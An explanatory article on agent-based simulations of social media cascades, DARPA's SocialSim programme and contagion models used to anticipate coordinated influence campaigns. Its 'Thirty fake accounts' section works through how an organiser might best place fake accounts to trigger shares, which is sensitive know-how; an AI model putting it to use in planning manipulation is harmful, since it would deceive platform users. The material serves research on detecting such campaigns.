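# Agent-based simulation of information cascades and the anticipation of coordinated influence campaigns

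## Cascades, influence campaigns and agent-based models

An agent-based model of a social media platform is a computer simulation of many artificial users, or agents, that each follow their own rules for posting, sharing, voting and following. Researchers use these models to study how content spreads. In the late 2010s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began paying research teams to build them for Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and the software-sharing site GitHub. It did so partly in the hope of anticipating influence campaigns, in which several accounts work together to shift what other people see or believe while hiding their coordination. Whether the models can help with this depends on how well they match reality, and in which respects. A model may predict next week's tweet count well and still be far too unreliable to support an accusation of manipulation.

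### Cascades and campaigns

When someone posts a tweet, a few followers retweet it, and some of their own followers retweet it again, the shares form a tree called an information cascade, with the first tweet at its root. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020) uses the word "seed" for the root tweet. *Modelling structure and predicting dynamics of discussion threads in online boards* (2018) treats the comments under each Reddit post as a "discussion tree" and models its shape and growth. Size alone describes a cascade poorly. A thousand people who all retweet one celebrity make a tree as large as a thousand people who pass a rumour from friend to friend, but the celebrity's tree is one step deep and the rumour's may be twenty. Pasting a text into a new post also extends a cascade, but the platform may not record a link between the two posts, in which case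 a researcher has to infer it.

Economists use the same phrase for something narrower. People decide one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose but not what they knew, and at some point it becomes reasonable to copy the earlier choices and disregard one's own information. Suppose an experimenter picks one of two urns at random. Urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*; urn B holds one *a* and two *b*. Each participant draws a ball in private, puts it back and announces a guess about the urn, going by the ball they drew if the odds are even. Every *a* doubles the odds on urn A and every *b* halves them. If the first two participants both announce A, the third can work out that both drew an *a*, so even if the third draws a *b*, the odds are still two to one for A. The third participant therefore says A, and so does everyone afterwards, whatever they draw and even if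 the urn is B. A retweet tree requires no such reasoning, since people share things because they find them funny, agree with them or want to mock them. From here on, "cascade" means a retweet tree.

Campaigns try to start cascades or make them look bigger than they are. *Multi-Modal Embeddings for Isolating Cross-Platform Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) describes coordinated operations as several accounts posting, within a short time, content that advances a shared agenda. This includes marketing and social activism as well as state disinformation, so a charity that openly asks its supporters to post at noon would fit the description. Here, an influence campaign means a coordinated operation that also involves concealment. Concealment is the hard part to establish because records of platform activity contain times and texts but seldom show who gave the instructions.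 Everything users do outside a campaign counts as organic activity.

*Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer, 2020) studies a disinformation campaign against the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in the Syrian civil war, and attributes it to Russia and its allies. The study found small groups that repeatedly shared identical text, and sets of dozens of accounts that spread the same news from multiple websites in coordination. This is manipulated amplification, in which coordinated or fake accounts produce shares, votes, stars or follows to make content look popular, so that each repeat looks to other users like interest from another person.

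### One simulated hour

In a simulated Twitter, each agent consists of stored facts (which accounts it follows, how often it posts, which topics it has shared before) and a rule for choosing an action based on the tweets it is shown. For example, at 9:04 a.m. in simulated time, the program activates an agent that is due to act, given its usual rate of activity. The program shows it a few dozen recent tweets, mostly from accounts it follows. The rule gives each tweet a chance of being shared, which is higher for familiar topics, and a random draw leads the agent to retweet one about a protest. The program then adds a line to the event log, which records who did what to which content and when.

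That retweet is now in the feeds of the agent's two hundred followers. One of them wakes at 9:10, sees it and does nothing. Another wakes at 9:31, after two of its contacts have shared the tweet, and shares it too. The model counts an exposure each time a user sees the tweet or a contact's action on it. A fourth agent ignores its feed and writes something new, which becomes the root of another tree. By ten o'clock the log contains several cascades, although the model has no explicit rule for cascades. A second run with different random draws would produce a different sequence of events, so a single run is weak evidence of what is likely.

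Murić, Tregubov and colleagues (2020), in *Massive Cross-Platform Simulations of Online Social Networks*, built agents that work broadly this way. The agents wait their turn in a queue, which can also hold triggers that set off a burst of activity, as a news event might. Murić and colleagues could see which posts people had commented on but not which they had looked at and passed over, so the exposures in the simulation are partly guesswork.

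The older alternative is an equation for the whole population, of the kind that epidemiologists use for infections. If *N* people could share a story and *I* of them have done so, a simple version is:

new sharers per hour = β × *I* × (1 − *I*/*N*)

Here β stands for how readily the story passes on. With 10,000 people, 100 sharers and β at 0.5, the equation gives about 50 new sharers in the next hour. It takes no longer to solve for ten million people than for ten thousand. But it gives the same 50 whether the first 100 sharers are journalists with large followings or fake accounts that only follow one another, and that difference is central to studying manipulation. An agent-based model can represent it, but needs more computing time and many more assumptions about individual behaviour.

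Those assumptions have always been the weak point. Some researchers now use a large language model to generate the agents' decisions and posts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) observe in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that this has revived both interest in agent-based models and the old concerns about their empirical grounding.

### The SocialSim programme

DARPA's SocialSim programme (Computational Simulation of Online Social Behavior) was meant to improve on the US government's existing methods. According to DARPA's *SocialSim* programme page, the government used small teams of experts to "speculate how information may spread online". These exercises took a long time to organise, covered only a fraction of the real population, and had unknown accuracy. DARPA wanted accurate, large-scale simulations to help analyse adversaries' disinformation campaigns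 and get critical information to people during disaster relief.

*Computational Simulation of Online Social Behavior (SocialSim)* (Pfautz, 2017) presented the plan to prospective bidders, with expected funding of $42 million. The briefing lists training, wargaming and forecasting as the benefits of simulation. It also defines accuracy, which is less common in this field than one might expect. A simulation is accurate when its results replicate real-world data, and its degree of accuracy depends on the measure. In the briefing's illustration, a model might score 70 to 80 per cent on the likelihood and size of a recurring cascade but under 60 per cent on the time between bursts. The organisation that tested the simulations was not allowed to build one. Proposals to target specific individuals were out of scope.

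Progress was to come through challenges, in which teams simulated a stretch of time whose real log the evaluators would use for scoring. For one covering GitHub, Reddit and Twitter, Murić and colleagues describe the sequence:

- **Training data.** Teams received 32 months of relevant activity from GitHub and Reddit and 19 months from Twitter, up to the end of August 2017, and built their models on it.
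- **Initial conditions.** On the day of the challenge they received a further two weeks of data, from immediately before the test period. A gap could separate these weeks from the training data.
- **Simulation.** The models then ran for six simulated weeks and produced a list of every action by the relevant users on all three platforms.
- **Comparison.** The evaluators set that list against the real log.

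The two-week window gives the agents live conversations to join, which they would not have if the simulation started from an empty platform. After the window, the simulation receives no more real data, so errors can compound. A cascade that wrongly takes off in the first week after the window changes what thousands of agents see in the second.

A simulated log can have the right number of retweets but attach nearly all of them to the wrong people. The December 2018 challenge therefore used 57 accuracy measurements covering individual users, communities, pieces of content and the whole population (Garibay, Oghaz and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Agent*). The evaluation also assessed how well a model generalised, how well its results could be explained and how useful it was for experiments.

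### From software to geopolitics

SocialSim's subjects became more contested as the programme went on. It started with GitHub, where people store and jointly develop software. In *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem*, Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2019) had to simulate roughly 3 million users taking 30 million actions on 6 million repositories, or project folders, in February 2018. Each line of output gave a time, event type, user and repository. The events included starring a repository, which is an obvious thing to fake because it publicly signals approval.

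The December 2018 challenge moved to cryptocurrencies, cyber threats and software vulnerabilities, and followed them across GitHub, Reddit and Twitter. Vulnerabilities are well suited to tracking because each has a unique public identifier that researchers can search for on any platform. Cryptocurrencies added a topic in which people had money at stake. The project page for the University of South Florida's *Computational Simulation of Online Social Behavior (SocialSim)* lists pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up an asset to sell it, among the scenarios its team hoped to help analyse.

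The SocialSim programme studied a known campaign, the one concerning the White Helmets. *Multilingual Multimodal Digital Deception Detection and Disinformation Spread across Social Platforms* (2019) describes a framework, developed under the programme, for measuring cascades, recurring bursts, persistent groups and coordinated effort across platforms. Such measurements are far from enough to establish what a campaign achieved. Iamnitchi, who worked on the South Florida project, says in *Modelling Multi-Platform Information Diffusion in Social Media* that the White Helmets campaign's effect on the spread of information is hard to measure, in part because platforms had removed accounts and content and because seeing a post is different from retweeting it.

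The Venezuela case added fast-moving offline events. In early 2019 Juan Guaidó and Nicolás Maduro each claimed to be the country's rightful president. In *Experimental Evaluation of Baselines for Forecasting Social Media Timeseries*, Ng, Mubang and colleagues (2022) used a dataset of almost 14 million Twitter actions by about a million users during this crisis. They trained their models on the period around Guaidó's declaration as interim president and tested them on the violent standoffs over humanitarian aid that followed, so the test events were unlike the training events. Iamnitchi's slides present Venezuela as a case of online talk reacting to outside events, the White Helmets as a coordinated campaign, and software vulnerabilities as organic discussion.

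The last two subjects, China's infrastructure projects in Pakistan and in East Africa, are hard to place in those categories. Ng and colleagues cite reports that Pakistani and Chinese state actors strategically promoted the Pakistan project online, while its opponents spread unfavourable stories about it. The same log contains both organic argument and organised promotion, with no reliable labels to distinguish them.

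*Simulating User-Level Twitter Activity with XGBoost and Probabilistic Hybrid Models* (2022) suggests why a government might want forecasts on such subjects: a rise in tweets about protests could mean civil unrest, and predicted activity around the Pakistan project could help it understand public opinion better. Inferring unrest or opinion from the number of tweets is less reliable than forecasting that number. If a campaign produces many of the tweets, a model may predict their number perfectly and still mislead its users about what the public thinks.

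### Forecasts, what-if questions and norms

People want at least three things from these simulations, and evidence that a model is good for one of them is weak evidence that it is good for the others.

Forecasting is the easiest to check. An analyst might want to know how many tweets about arrests in Venezuela will appear next week. The forecast is tested on a held-out period, a stretch of real data not used to build the model. The model has to match the quantity of interest on the timescale of interest, but it does not have to be right about why people tweet. Ng and colleagues found that a replay baseline, which repeats the recent past and contains no theory of behaviour, was a strong competitor, especially for the next day.

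What-if questions concern how users would respond if a campaign acted, or if someone intervened against it. The University of Central Florida's *Deep Agent* project offers a toolkit for testing such interventions, and the university's *SocialSim Research Contributions* includes a paper with an agent-based model in which organised "conspirators" spread disinformation and organised "inoculators" try to block it. For what-if questions, a match with a held-out period is much weaker evidence, because the real log covers only what happened. Two models could reproduce the same week of tweets equally well, even if users in one share a story because their contacts shared it and users in the other share it because they all read the same newspaper. If a hundred fake accounts then pushed a new story, the first model may produce a large cascade and the second almost none. Choosing between them requires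 evidence about how exposure changes behaviour, ideally from an experiment.

To detect campaigns, an analyst may simulate organic activity and treat large departures from it as suspicious. The model must then reproduce both the average level of organic activity and how much it varies, including the rare bursts that happen without any campaign. Otherwise an ordinary viral joke will look like an operation. Outside events can also be mistaken for campaigns, since a sudden rise in Venezuelan tweets may follow a national power cut. If the training data already contain a campaign, as the White Helmets data do, the model may learn the manipulation as part of normal behaviour.

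Simulations can also supply test data for detectors. Real logs rarely come with a reliable list of the accounts that belonged to a campaign, but a researcher who adds manipulators to a simulation knows which accounts they are. Those manipulators behave as the researcher assumes manipulators do, so how well the test predicts a detector's performance on real campaigns depends on whether real campaigns behave the same way.

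## Rules for when a user passes something on

In the simulated hour described earlier, one agent shared a tweet about a protest after two of its contacts had shared it. The second contact's share may have given the agent another chance to notice the tweet and like it. Or the agent may never share a story until at least two contacts have. A programmer has to choose between rules like these before running the simulation, and the choice affects which simulated campaigns succeed. The basic options come from four older models, which marketing researchers and sociologists developed to explain sales of new products, word of mouth, riots and social movements.

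### Independent exposures

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model in 1969 for forecasting sales of new products. In the Bass model, people adopt a product either because of something outside the population, such as advertising, or because other people already have it. For a story that *I* of *N* people have shared so far, the model gives:

new sharers per day = (*p* + *q* × *I*/*N*) × (*N* − *I*)

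Here *p* is the strength of outside influence, *q* is the strength of influence from other people, and *N* − *I* is the number of people who have not yet shared. Each day's new sharers join *I*, and the calculation repeats. When *p* is zero, this is the infection equation from the previous section with *q* in place of β.

In a population of 10,000 people, with *p* at 0.001 and *q* at 0.4, ten people share on the first day, all because of outside influence. Once 1,000 have shared, the equation gives 369 new sharers a day, only nine of them due to outside influence. Daily sharing peaks on day 18, and doubling the outside influence brings the peak forward by only two days. On a social media platform, the outside influence might be a television report about a power cut. Researchers call this an exogenous signal, and they call the influence of other users endogenous.

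Nobody in the Bass model ever loses interest, so the story eventually reaches everyone if *p* is above zero. The model can therefore predict only when a large cascade will happen, not whether one will. This fits Twitter poorly, because most tweets get few or no retweets.

The model also assumes that each adopter has the same effect on everyone who has not yet adopted. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2001), in *Using Complex Systems Analysis to Advance Marketing Theory Development*, dropped that assumption by simulating individuals who each respond to their own surroundings. In their word-of-mouth model of the same year, each person has strong ties to a small group of friends and weak ties to acquaintances in other groups. *Talk of the network*, a notebook that replicates the model in code, gives a person's chance of hearing about the product in one period as:

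1 − (1 − α) × (1 − β_w)^*j* × (1 − β_s)^*m*

The person has *j* informed acquaintances, who each pass on the news with probability β_w, and *m* informed friends, who each pass it on with probability β_s. Advertising informs the person with probability α. The formula multiplies the chances that each source fails and subtracts the result from one. With three informed acquaintances at 0.015, two informed friends at 0.07 and advertising at 0.0005, the person has a 17 per cent chance of hearing the news. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the person becomes informed if the number is below 0.17.

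The notebook repeats this for 3,000 people until 95 per cent of them know the news. In its slowest setting, where each person had five strong and five weak ties, that took 154 periods. Raising either number to 29 cut the time to 47 periods, even though each weak tie was only half as likely to pass on the news. A friend's news tends to be known already within the group, whereas an acquaintance can bring it into a group that has not heard it.

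In this model, informed people try to pass the information on in every period. Computer scientists usually use a stricter version, the independent cascade model, in which a new sharer gets only one chance with each contact. This suits a social media feed better because a tweet soon drops out of view. In each round, the program makes one random draw for each new sharer's contacts who have not shared yet, and it stops when a round produces no new sharers.

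If everyone has *k* contacts and each contact who sees a tweet shares it with probability β, a new sharer has *k* − 1 contacts left to reach and brings in β(*k* − 1) more sharers on average. A cascade can grow to cover much of the network if this average is above one, but dies out if it is below one. With ten contacts and β at 0.10, the average is 0.9 and a tweet averages about ten shares in total. With β at 0.12, the average is 1.08 and a very large cascade becomes possible, although more than four out of five tweets still die out early. A modeller who sets β to 0.10 when the true value is 0.12 will therefore miss the largest cascades.

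### Thresholds

Exposures can also have a combined effect. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join first. Someone with a threshold of zero will riot even if nobody else does, while a respectable citizen with a lot to lose from an arrest might have a threshold of 80 per cent. Granovetter meant the idea to apply to rumours too, since some people need to hear a story from several others before they believe it enough to repeat it.

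Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody joins in. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

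To work out the result for any crowd, let *r*(*t*) be the proportion rioting at time *t* and *F*(*x*) the proportion of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

When a proportion *r* of people have joined the riot, the proportion at the next step is *F*(*r*), the share of people with thresholds of *r* or lower. If 60 per cent have joined, for example, the next proportion is the share with thresholds of 60 per cent or lower. The riot grows as long as *F*(*r*) is larger than *r* and stops at the first point where they are equal. A large cascade requires *F*(*r*) to stay above *r* until most people have joined, and one gap in the distribution of thresholds can end it early.

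The outcome can be very sensitive to how widely people's thresholds vary. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and changed only the spread. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, the riot ended with around six people or fewer. Just above that, nearly everyone joined. A simulation with the right average threshold but a slightly wrong spread could be off by 90 rioters.

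Chance also affects the outcome. Suppose thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent and a random 100 residents gather. In 37 per cent of such crowds, nobody has a threshold of zero, so nothing happens. In another 14 per cent, one person starts but nobody has a threshold low enough to join. More than half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, though the city has the thresholds for a full riot. Even someone who knew the city's thresholds exactly could forecast only the probability of a riot on a given evening.

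Everyone in Granovetter's basic model can see the whole crowd. In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts instead placed people in a network, where they see only their own contacts and act once a fraction φ of those contacts have acted. Watts calls someone with *k* contacts "vulnerable" if one active contact is enough, which means that φ is no larger than 1/*k*. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) calls people who need more "stable". With a threshold φ of 25 per cent, a user with four contacts is vulnerable and a user with five is stable.

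One sharer can set off a large cascade only if the vulnerable users link up across the network. According to *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion*, the boundary lies where the two sides of this condition are equal:

Σ *k*(*k* − 1) × ρ(*k*) × *P*(*k*) > *z*

*P*(*k*) is the proportion of users with *k* contacts, ρ(*k*) is the proportion of those users who are vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of contacts. The sum runs over all values of *k*. The factor *k* is included because a story is more likely to reach a user with many contacts, and *k* − 1 is the number of contacts the story can go to next. If everyone has three contacts and a threshold of 25 per cent, the left side is 6 and the right side is 3, so a large cascade is possible. If everyone has ten contacts at the same threshold, nobody is vulnerable and the left side is zero.

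More contacts make infection-like spread easier but can make threshold cascades harder. An extra contact is one more chance to catch an infection, but for someone with a fractional threshold it may be one more person who has not acted. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares the two rules for networks in which people have similar numbers of contacts. Infection-like spread takes off when the transmission rate is above one divided by the average number of contacts, while threshold cascades need the threshold φ to be below that number.

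Meeting the condition shows only that a large cascade can happen. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) points out that it does not show how likely a particular first sharer is to start one, or how big it will be. Watts ran simulations to find the sizes, according to the review *The structure and function of complex networks*. The condition also assumes that the initial sharers are a vanishingly small part of the population. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that a large cascade occurs whatever the threshold if there are enough initial sharers. An organiser with many fake accounts can provide many of them.

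### Complex contagion

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple from complex contagion by the number of sources a person needs. A contagion is simple if contact with one source can be enough and complex if people need two or more. Sources are counted separately from exposures, so one account that posts a rumour thirty times is a single source providing thirty exposures. If each exposure succeeds with probability *P*, the chance of catching the contagion after *E* exposures is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*E*, even if all the exposures come from the same person.

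Complex contagion, in which people need several sources before they act, is likely where behaviour is demanding, risky or controversial. A strange story gains credibility when several people tell it, and joining a protest feels more legitimate once several friends have joined. Someone can pass on a football score after hearing it from one person. A threshold rule can describe either kind of spread. A threshold of one-eighth of contacts means one source for someone with eight contacts and six for someone with 48.

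The number of sources matters most where a story must cross from one group to another. A simple contagion can cross between two distant groups through a single friendship, but a complex one needs several overlapping ties, which Centola and Macy call a wide bridge. They worked out the required width for people arranged in a ring, each tied to the *z* nearest people. If a person needs *a* active contacts, the bridge between neighbouring groups must contain at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, and the ring provides at most *z*(*z* + 2)/8. With four contacts each, the ring provides three ties, which is exactly enough when people need two active contacts but too few when they need three.

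Centola and Macy then simulated 40,000 people on a grid with eight neighbours each. They activated one person and all of that person's neighbours, updated the others in random order, and gradually replaced local ties with random long-distance ones. Simple contagions, which need only one source, spread faster as ties were replaced. When people needed two sources, cascades reached almost everyone until about 10 per cent of ties were random, then began to fail almost every time. When people needed three, this happened at about 3 per cent. Rewiring removes a local tie that helped supply the required sources, and the long-distance tie that replaces it can't supply enough of them alone.

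Very well-connected people are also less useful for complex contagion than their number of connections suggests. Under a fractional threshold, having many contacts who have not acted makes them less likely to act, and once they do act, they are still only one source for each follower. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) concludes that interventions should focus on hubs for simple contagions and on clusters for complex ones. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) reports that standard measures of network centrality approximate complex contagion poorly. An analyst who ranks accounts by those measures may be watching the wrong accounts.

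### Thirty fake accounts

A hypothetical campaign shows how much the rule matters. An organiser controls thirty fake accounts, each of which can gain only one real follower. The organiser could give thirty users one fake contact each, or ten users three each. All thirty accounts then post the same story once, before any genuine contact has shared it, and every follower sees it.

Suppose each exposure has an independent chance of 0.1 of producing a share. Thirty users with one exposure each produce an expected 30 × 0.1 = 3.0 shares. A user with three exposures shares with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, so ten such users produce an expected 2.71. Concentrating the accounts on fewer users slightly lowers the expected number of shares, because the second and third exposures have no effect on someone who would have shared after the first. The chance that nobody shares is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent,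 in both cases.

Now suppose each user has ten contacts, including any fake ones, and shares once 25 per cent of them have. One fake contact makes 10 per cent, so none of the thirty users shares. Three make 30 per cent, so all ten do. Other thresholds change the answer again:

| Rule | One fake contact for each of 30 users | Three fake contacts for each of 10 users |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chance of 0.1 per exposure | 3.0 expected shares | 2.71 expected shares |
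| Threshold of 10% | 30 shares | 10 shares |
| Threshold of 25% | 0 shares | 10 shares |
| Threshold of 40% | 0 shares | 0 shares |

An organiser who cannot tell whether the first or the third row applies should concentrate the accounts, because this loses only 0.29 of a share if exposures are independent and gains ten shares if the threshold is 25 per cent. But if the threshold is 10 per cent, concentrating the accounts yields twenty fewer shares than spreading them, so the organiser needs to know more than that users follow some threshold rule.

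Even the definition of a contact affects the result. If the three fake accounts are added to ten genuine contacts, they make up three of thirteen, or 23 per cent, and nobody shares. The organiser would then need four fake accounts per user and could reach only seven users. If a user instead needs three sources, however many contacts they have, all ten users share.

Whether the cascade continues depends on how the ten users are connected. If they belong to one close-knit group, other members may have three of them as contacts and share as well. If they are strangers scattered across the platform, hardly anyone will see three of them share, and the cascade ends at ten.

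### What people do

Centola tested the effect of clustering in 2010, in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*. The 1,528 participants signed up to a health website and received anonymous "health buddies". Centola randomly assigned them to either a clustered network, where a participant's buddies tended to be buddies with one another, or a network with random ties. Everyone within a trial had the same number of buddies. When someone joined the site's health forum, their buddies got a message inviting them to join too. In the clustered networks, about 54 per cent of people joined, compared with 38 per cent in the random ones, and the behaviour spread roughly four times as fast. Participants were more likely to join after messages from several buddies than after one.

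Centola assigned the networks, so similarity between friends cannot explain the gap. But the result may not carry over to retweets, because joining a forum takes more effort than retweeting, and greater effort should make people more likely to wait for reinforcement.

In *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics* (2011), Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg calculated how likely Twitter users were to adopt each of 500 widely used hashtags after one contact had used it, after two, and so on. Typically the probability rose to a peak after a few contacts and then fell. For politically controversial hashtags, further contacts kept affecting adoption for longer, as complex contagion would predict. The effect faded sooner for hashtags that work as conversational games or catchphrases. A single rule for all content would miss this difference. The decline after many contacts fits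 neither a rule that gives each exposure an independent chance of success nor a threshold rule, and may partly reflect information overload.

The data came from ordinary use of Twitter, where friends tend to be alike. Someone with five contacts who tweet about a tax protest is probably already interested in tax protests and might have used the hashtag without seeing their tweets.

Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, tried to avoid this problem by creating the exposures themselves. Students at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 automated Twitter accounts with invented personalities, profile pictures and locations in the San Francisco Bay Area. Every day each account followed 100 to 200 people who seemed likely to follow back, and unfollowed those who had not done so within 24 hours. When someone followed one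 bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too. By November 2014 the bots had about 25,000 followers in total, and many people followed several of them.

The bots then promoted eight new hashtags, including #getyourflushot, #highfiveastranger and #BanksySF, the last of which spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. For each hashtag, every bot posted two original tweets, retweeted the first four tweets about it and another fifteen from accounts outside the botnet, and favourited every tweet about it. The messages were mostly friendly, but the experiment was otherwise a small influence campaign.

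Mønsted and colleagues knew which tweets the bots had put in front of a user but not which ones the user saw. They therefore assumed a chance *s* of seeing each tweet. In their simple model, each tweet that a user sees leads to a retweet with probability *b*, so after *n* tweets the chance of a retweet is:

1 − (1 − *b* × *s*)^*n*

Their complex model counts the distinct sources, *c*, from which the user saw at least one tweet. The chance of a retweet then follows an S-shaped curve between a low value *L* and a high value *H*:

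*L* + (*H* − *L*) / (1 + e^(−*w*(*c* − *c*₀)))

The curve is steepest at *c*₀, which acts as a soft threshold, and *w* sets how steep it is. Mønsted and colleagues compared how well the models fitted the retweets, using a standard score that penalises extra parameters. The complex model scored better at every value of *s* they tried, though only narrowly when *s* was below 0.1. The review *Complex Contagions* (2017) takes the experiment as evidence that hashtags spread as complex contagions.

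The experiment is good evidence that the number of sources a user saw was correlated with retweeting, but weaker evidence that each user had a threshold. Users were not randomly assigned to follow one bot or six. All the bots approached the same people, and those who followed six were willing to follow six unfamiliar accounts, so they may simply retweet more than others. The simple model in the comparison also gave everyone the same chance of retweeting, so the experiment did not test a simple rule under which some people are more susceptible than others.

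### Different rules, similar cascades

Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent contagion complexity*, showed that ignoring differences between communities can make simple contagion look complex. They simulated 256 people in two communities, with an average of 18 contacts each. Each exposure acted independently, with a transmission chance of 0.01 per period in one community and 0.04 in the other. When they fitted one rule to the whole population, they got the S-shaped curve that researchers usually read as a sign of complex contagion, although nobody in the simulation needed reinforcement.

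This happens because the number of active contacts is related to which community someone belongs to. In the more susceptible community, more people are active at any time, so its members have more active contacts. Suppose everyone with five active contacts comes from the less susceptible community and everyone with ten comes from the more susceptible one. Their chances of becoming active are 4.9 and 33.5 per cent, so doubling the number of active contacts appears to raise the chance almost sevenfold. Within either community, the chance would less than double. The effect disappeared when the two communities mixed freely or when Tang and colleagues assigned susceptibility regardless of community.

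Real platforms have many such groups. Cryptocurrency enthusiasts, for example, follow one another and are quicker than most people to share cryptocurrency news. A modeller who fits one rule to everybody may conclude that users need reinforcement, and so predict that a campaign would work best by concentrating its accounts, when scattering them would work slightly better.

Researchers often have only the cascades, which contain even less information about the rule. A retweet tree attaches each user to one earlier sharer, so someone who shared after seeing three contacts do so looks the same in the tree as someone who needed only one. The tree also omits users who saw the tweet and ignored it, so it cannot show how the chance of sharing changed with each exposure.

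Much of a tree's shape also follows from its size. Suppose the number of new sharers each sharer brings in follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*. The probability of a particular tree with *n* sharers is then e^(−*mn*) × *m*^(*n* − 1), multiplied by a factor that depends on how the tree branches but not on *m*. The part containing *m* is the same for all trees of the same size. A more infectious story therefore produces deeper trees overall only because it produces bigger ones, and among trees of the same size, deep ones are no more likely than they would be for a less infectious story.

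In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared real cascades of equal size. Their results are consistent with true and false news spreading through very similar processes that differ mainly in how infectious the stories are. An analyst who inferred a special mechanism for false stories from their unusually deep trees would have been misled by the size of the cascades. Cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still differed in shape after matching, so shape can contain some information. Juul and Ugander also found that differences between the classical models disappear after matching under some conditions but not others.

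The shape of a cascade may be partly guesswork, because platforms often credit every retweet to the original author and researchers have to infer which copy a user saw. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) examines how the assumptions behind that inference alter results, including structural virality, which is low when everyone copies the original and high when a story passes from person to person. Even modest changes in the assumptions shifted the distribution of structural virality by a statistically significant amount, with gaps of 2 to 12 percentage points between cumulative distributions. The gaps were 20 percentage points or more in comparisons with a method that infers links from timing.

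Recent attempts to tell the rules apart use more than the final tree. Tang and colleagues fitted models with one or two groups of users, then tested how well each predicted the behaviour of people left out of the fitting. Adding a second group greatly improved the predictions when two simple rules had generated the data, but did not improve them when a single complex rule had. In the two-rule case, the method also recovered both rules. *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* (2025) uses topology, the mathematics of shape, for the same problem. *Social Physics* (2026) notes that simple and complex contagion can occur at the same time, which may make the rules harder to separate on real platforms.

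Tang and colleagues have not yet found their effect in real data, and their test requires a complete map of who follows whom and a record of how many active contacts each person had at each point in time. Platform logs rarely provide that, and the SocialSim teams had to guess at exposures. A forecaster who also has to guess can at least run the simulation under several rules and report how far the results differ. For the thirty fake accounts, the expected number of shares under an independent chance of 0.1 and a threshold of 25 per cent ranges from zero to three if the accounts are scattered, and from about three to ten if they are concentrated.

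## Models built from create, post, vote and follow actions

The rules in the previous section have only one action, passing something on. A GitHub user can create a repository, add code to it, report a bug, or star or copy someone else's project, and a simulation has to represent the choice among these actions. A team that models several platforms would also rather not write a separate program for each. The University of Central Florida's Deep Agent project, which simulated GitHub, Reddit and Twitter for SocialSim, tried to solve both problems by translating each platform's actions into a few general ones. The university's *DARPA SocialSim* page lists a $6.2 million grant for the work, which ran from October 2017 to December 2021.

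### One vocabulary for three platforms

Garibay and colleagues describe every platform with four actions (create, post, vote and follow) and four entities (actor, content, action and space). The actor is the user and the space is where the activity happens, such as a repository or a subreddit, which is a Reddit forum on one topic. Here is one way to fill in the scheme:

| | GitHub | Reddit | Twitter |
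|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Repository | Subreddit | A user's timeline |
| Content | Code, bug reports, comments | Posts, comments | Tweets |
| Create | Create a repository | Start a post | Write a tweet |
| Post | Add code or a comment | Comment | Reply or quote |
| Vote | Star a repository | Upvote or downvote | Like |
| Follow | Follow a user | Join a subreddit | Follow a user |

With this vocabulary, one rule for voting can serve all three platforms, and every line of the event log has the same format.

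The retweet is missing from the table because it is hard to place. It puts content in front of new people, as a post does, but takes one click, like a vote. *Influence Cascades* (Senevirathna, Gunaratne and colleagues, 2021) uses three categories instead: initiating a conversation, contributing to one, and sharing. It classes the retweet as sharing, along with the GitHub star and the fork (a personal copy of a repository). It classes the quote tweet as contributing, although a quote tweet also shows the original to new people. These choices affect which behaviours a model treats as the same, though none of them is wrong.

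The vocabulary also covers more actions than the December 2018 challenge tested. It scored nine kinds of event on GitHub, including stars, while on Twitter it scored tweets, retweets, replies and quotes, and on Reddit only posts and comments. Stars were therefore the only votes scored, and follows were not scored on any platform. GitHub's list of logged events includes starring a repository, under the historical name WatchEvent, but not removing a star, following a user or viewing a page. Errors in predicting upvotes, likes and follows did not affect a model's score, although these are among the actions that fake accounts can most easily supply.

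### What a star, an upvote and a retweet do

Developers star GitHub repositories for several reasons. In a survey reported in *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 52.5 per cent of developers said they had starred a repository to show appreciation, 51.1 per cent to find it again later and 36.7 per cent because they used it, with many giving more than one reason. According to *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), starred repositories appear in followers' feeds, and stars add to a count that other developers see and can help a repository reach GitHub's trending page. A developer who stars a project as a bookmark therefore also recommends it to others, perhaps unintentionally.

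An upvote on Reddit helps a post rise in its subreddit for everyone who visits, but does not send it to the voter's followers. A retweet goes to the retweeter's followers under the retweeter's name. If an organiser has thirty fake accounts with no followers, their retweets directly reach nobody, but their upvotes or stars may affect what thousands of strangers see. A model with a single "vote" or "share" action can't represent that difference unless the programmer adds separate rules for reach.

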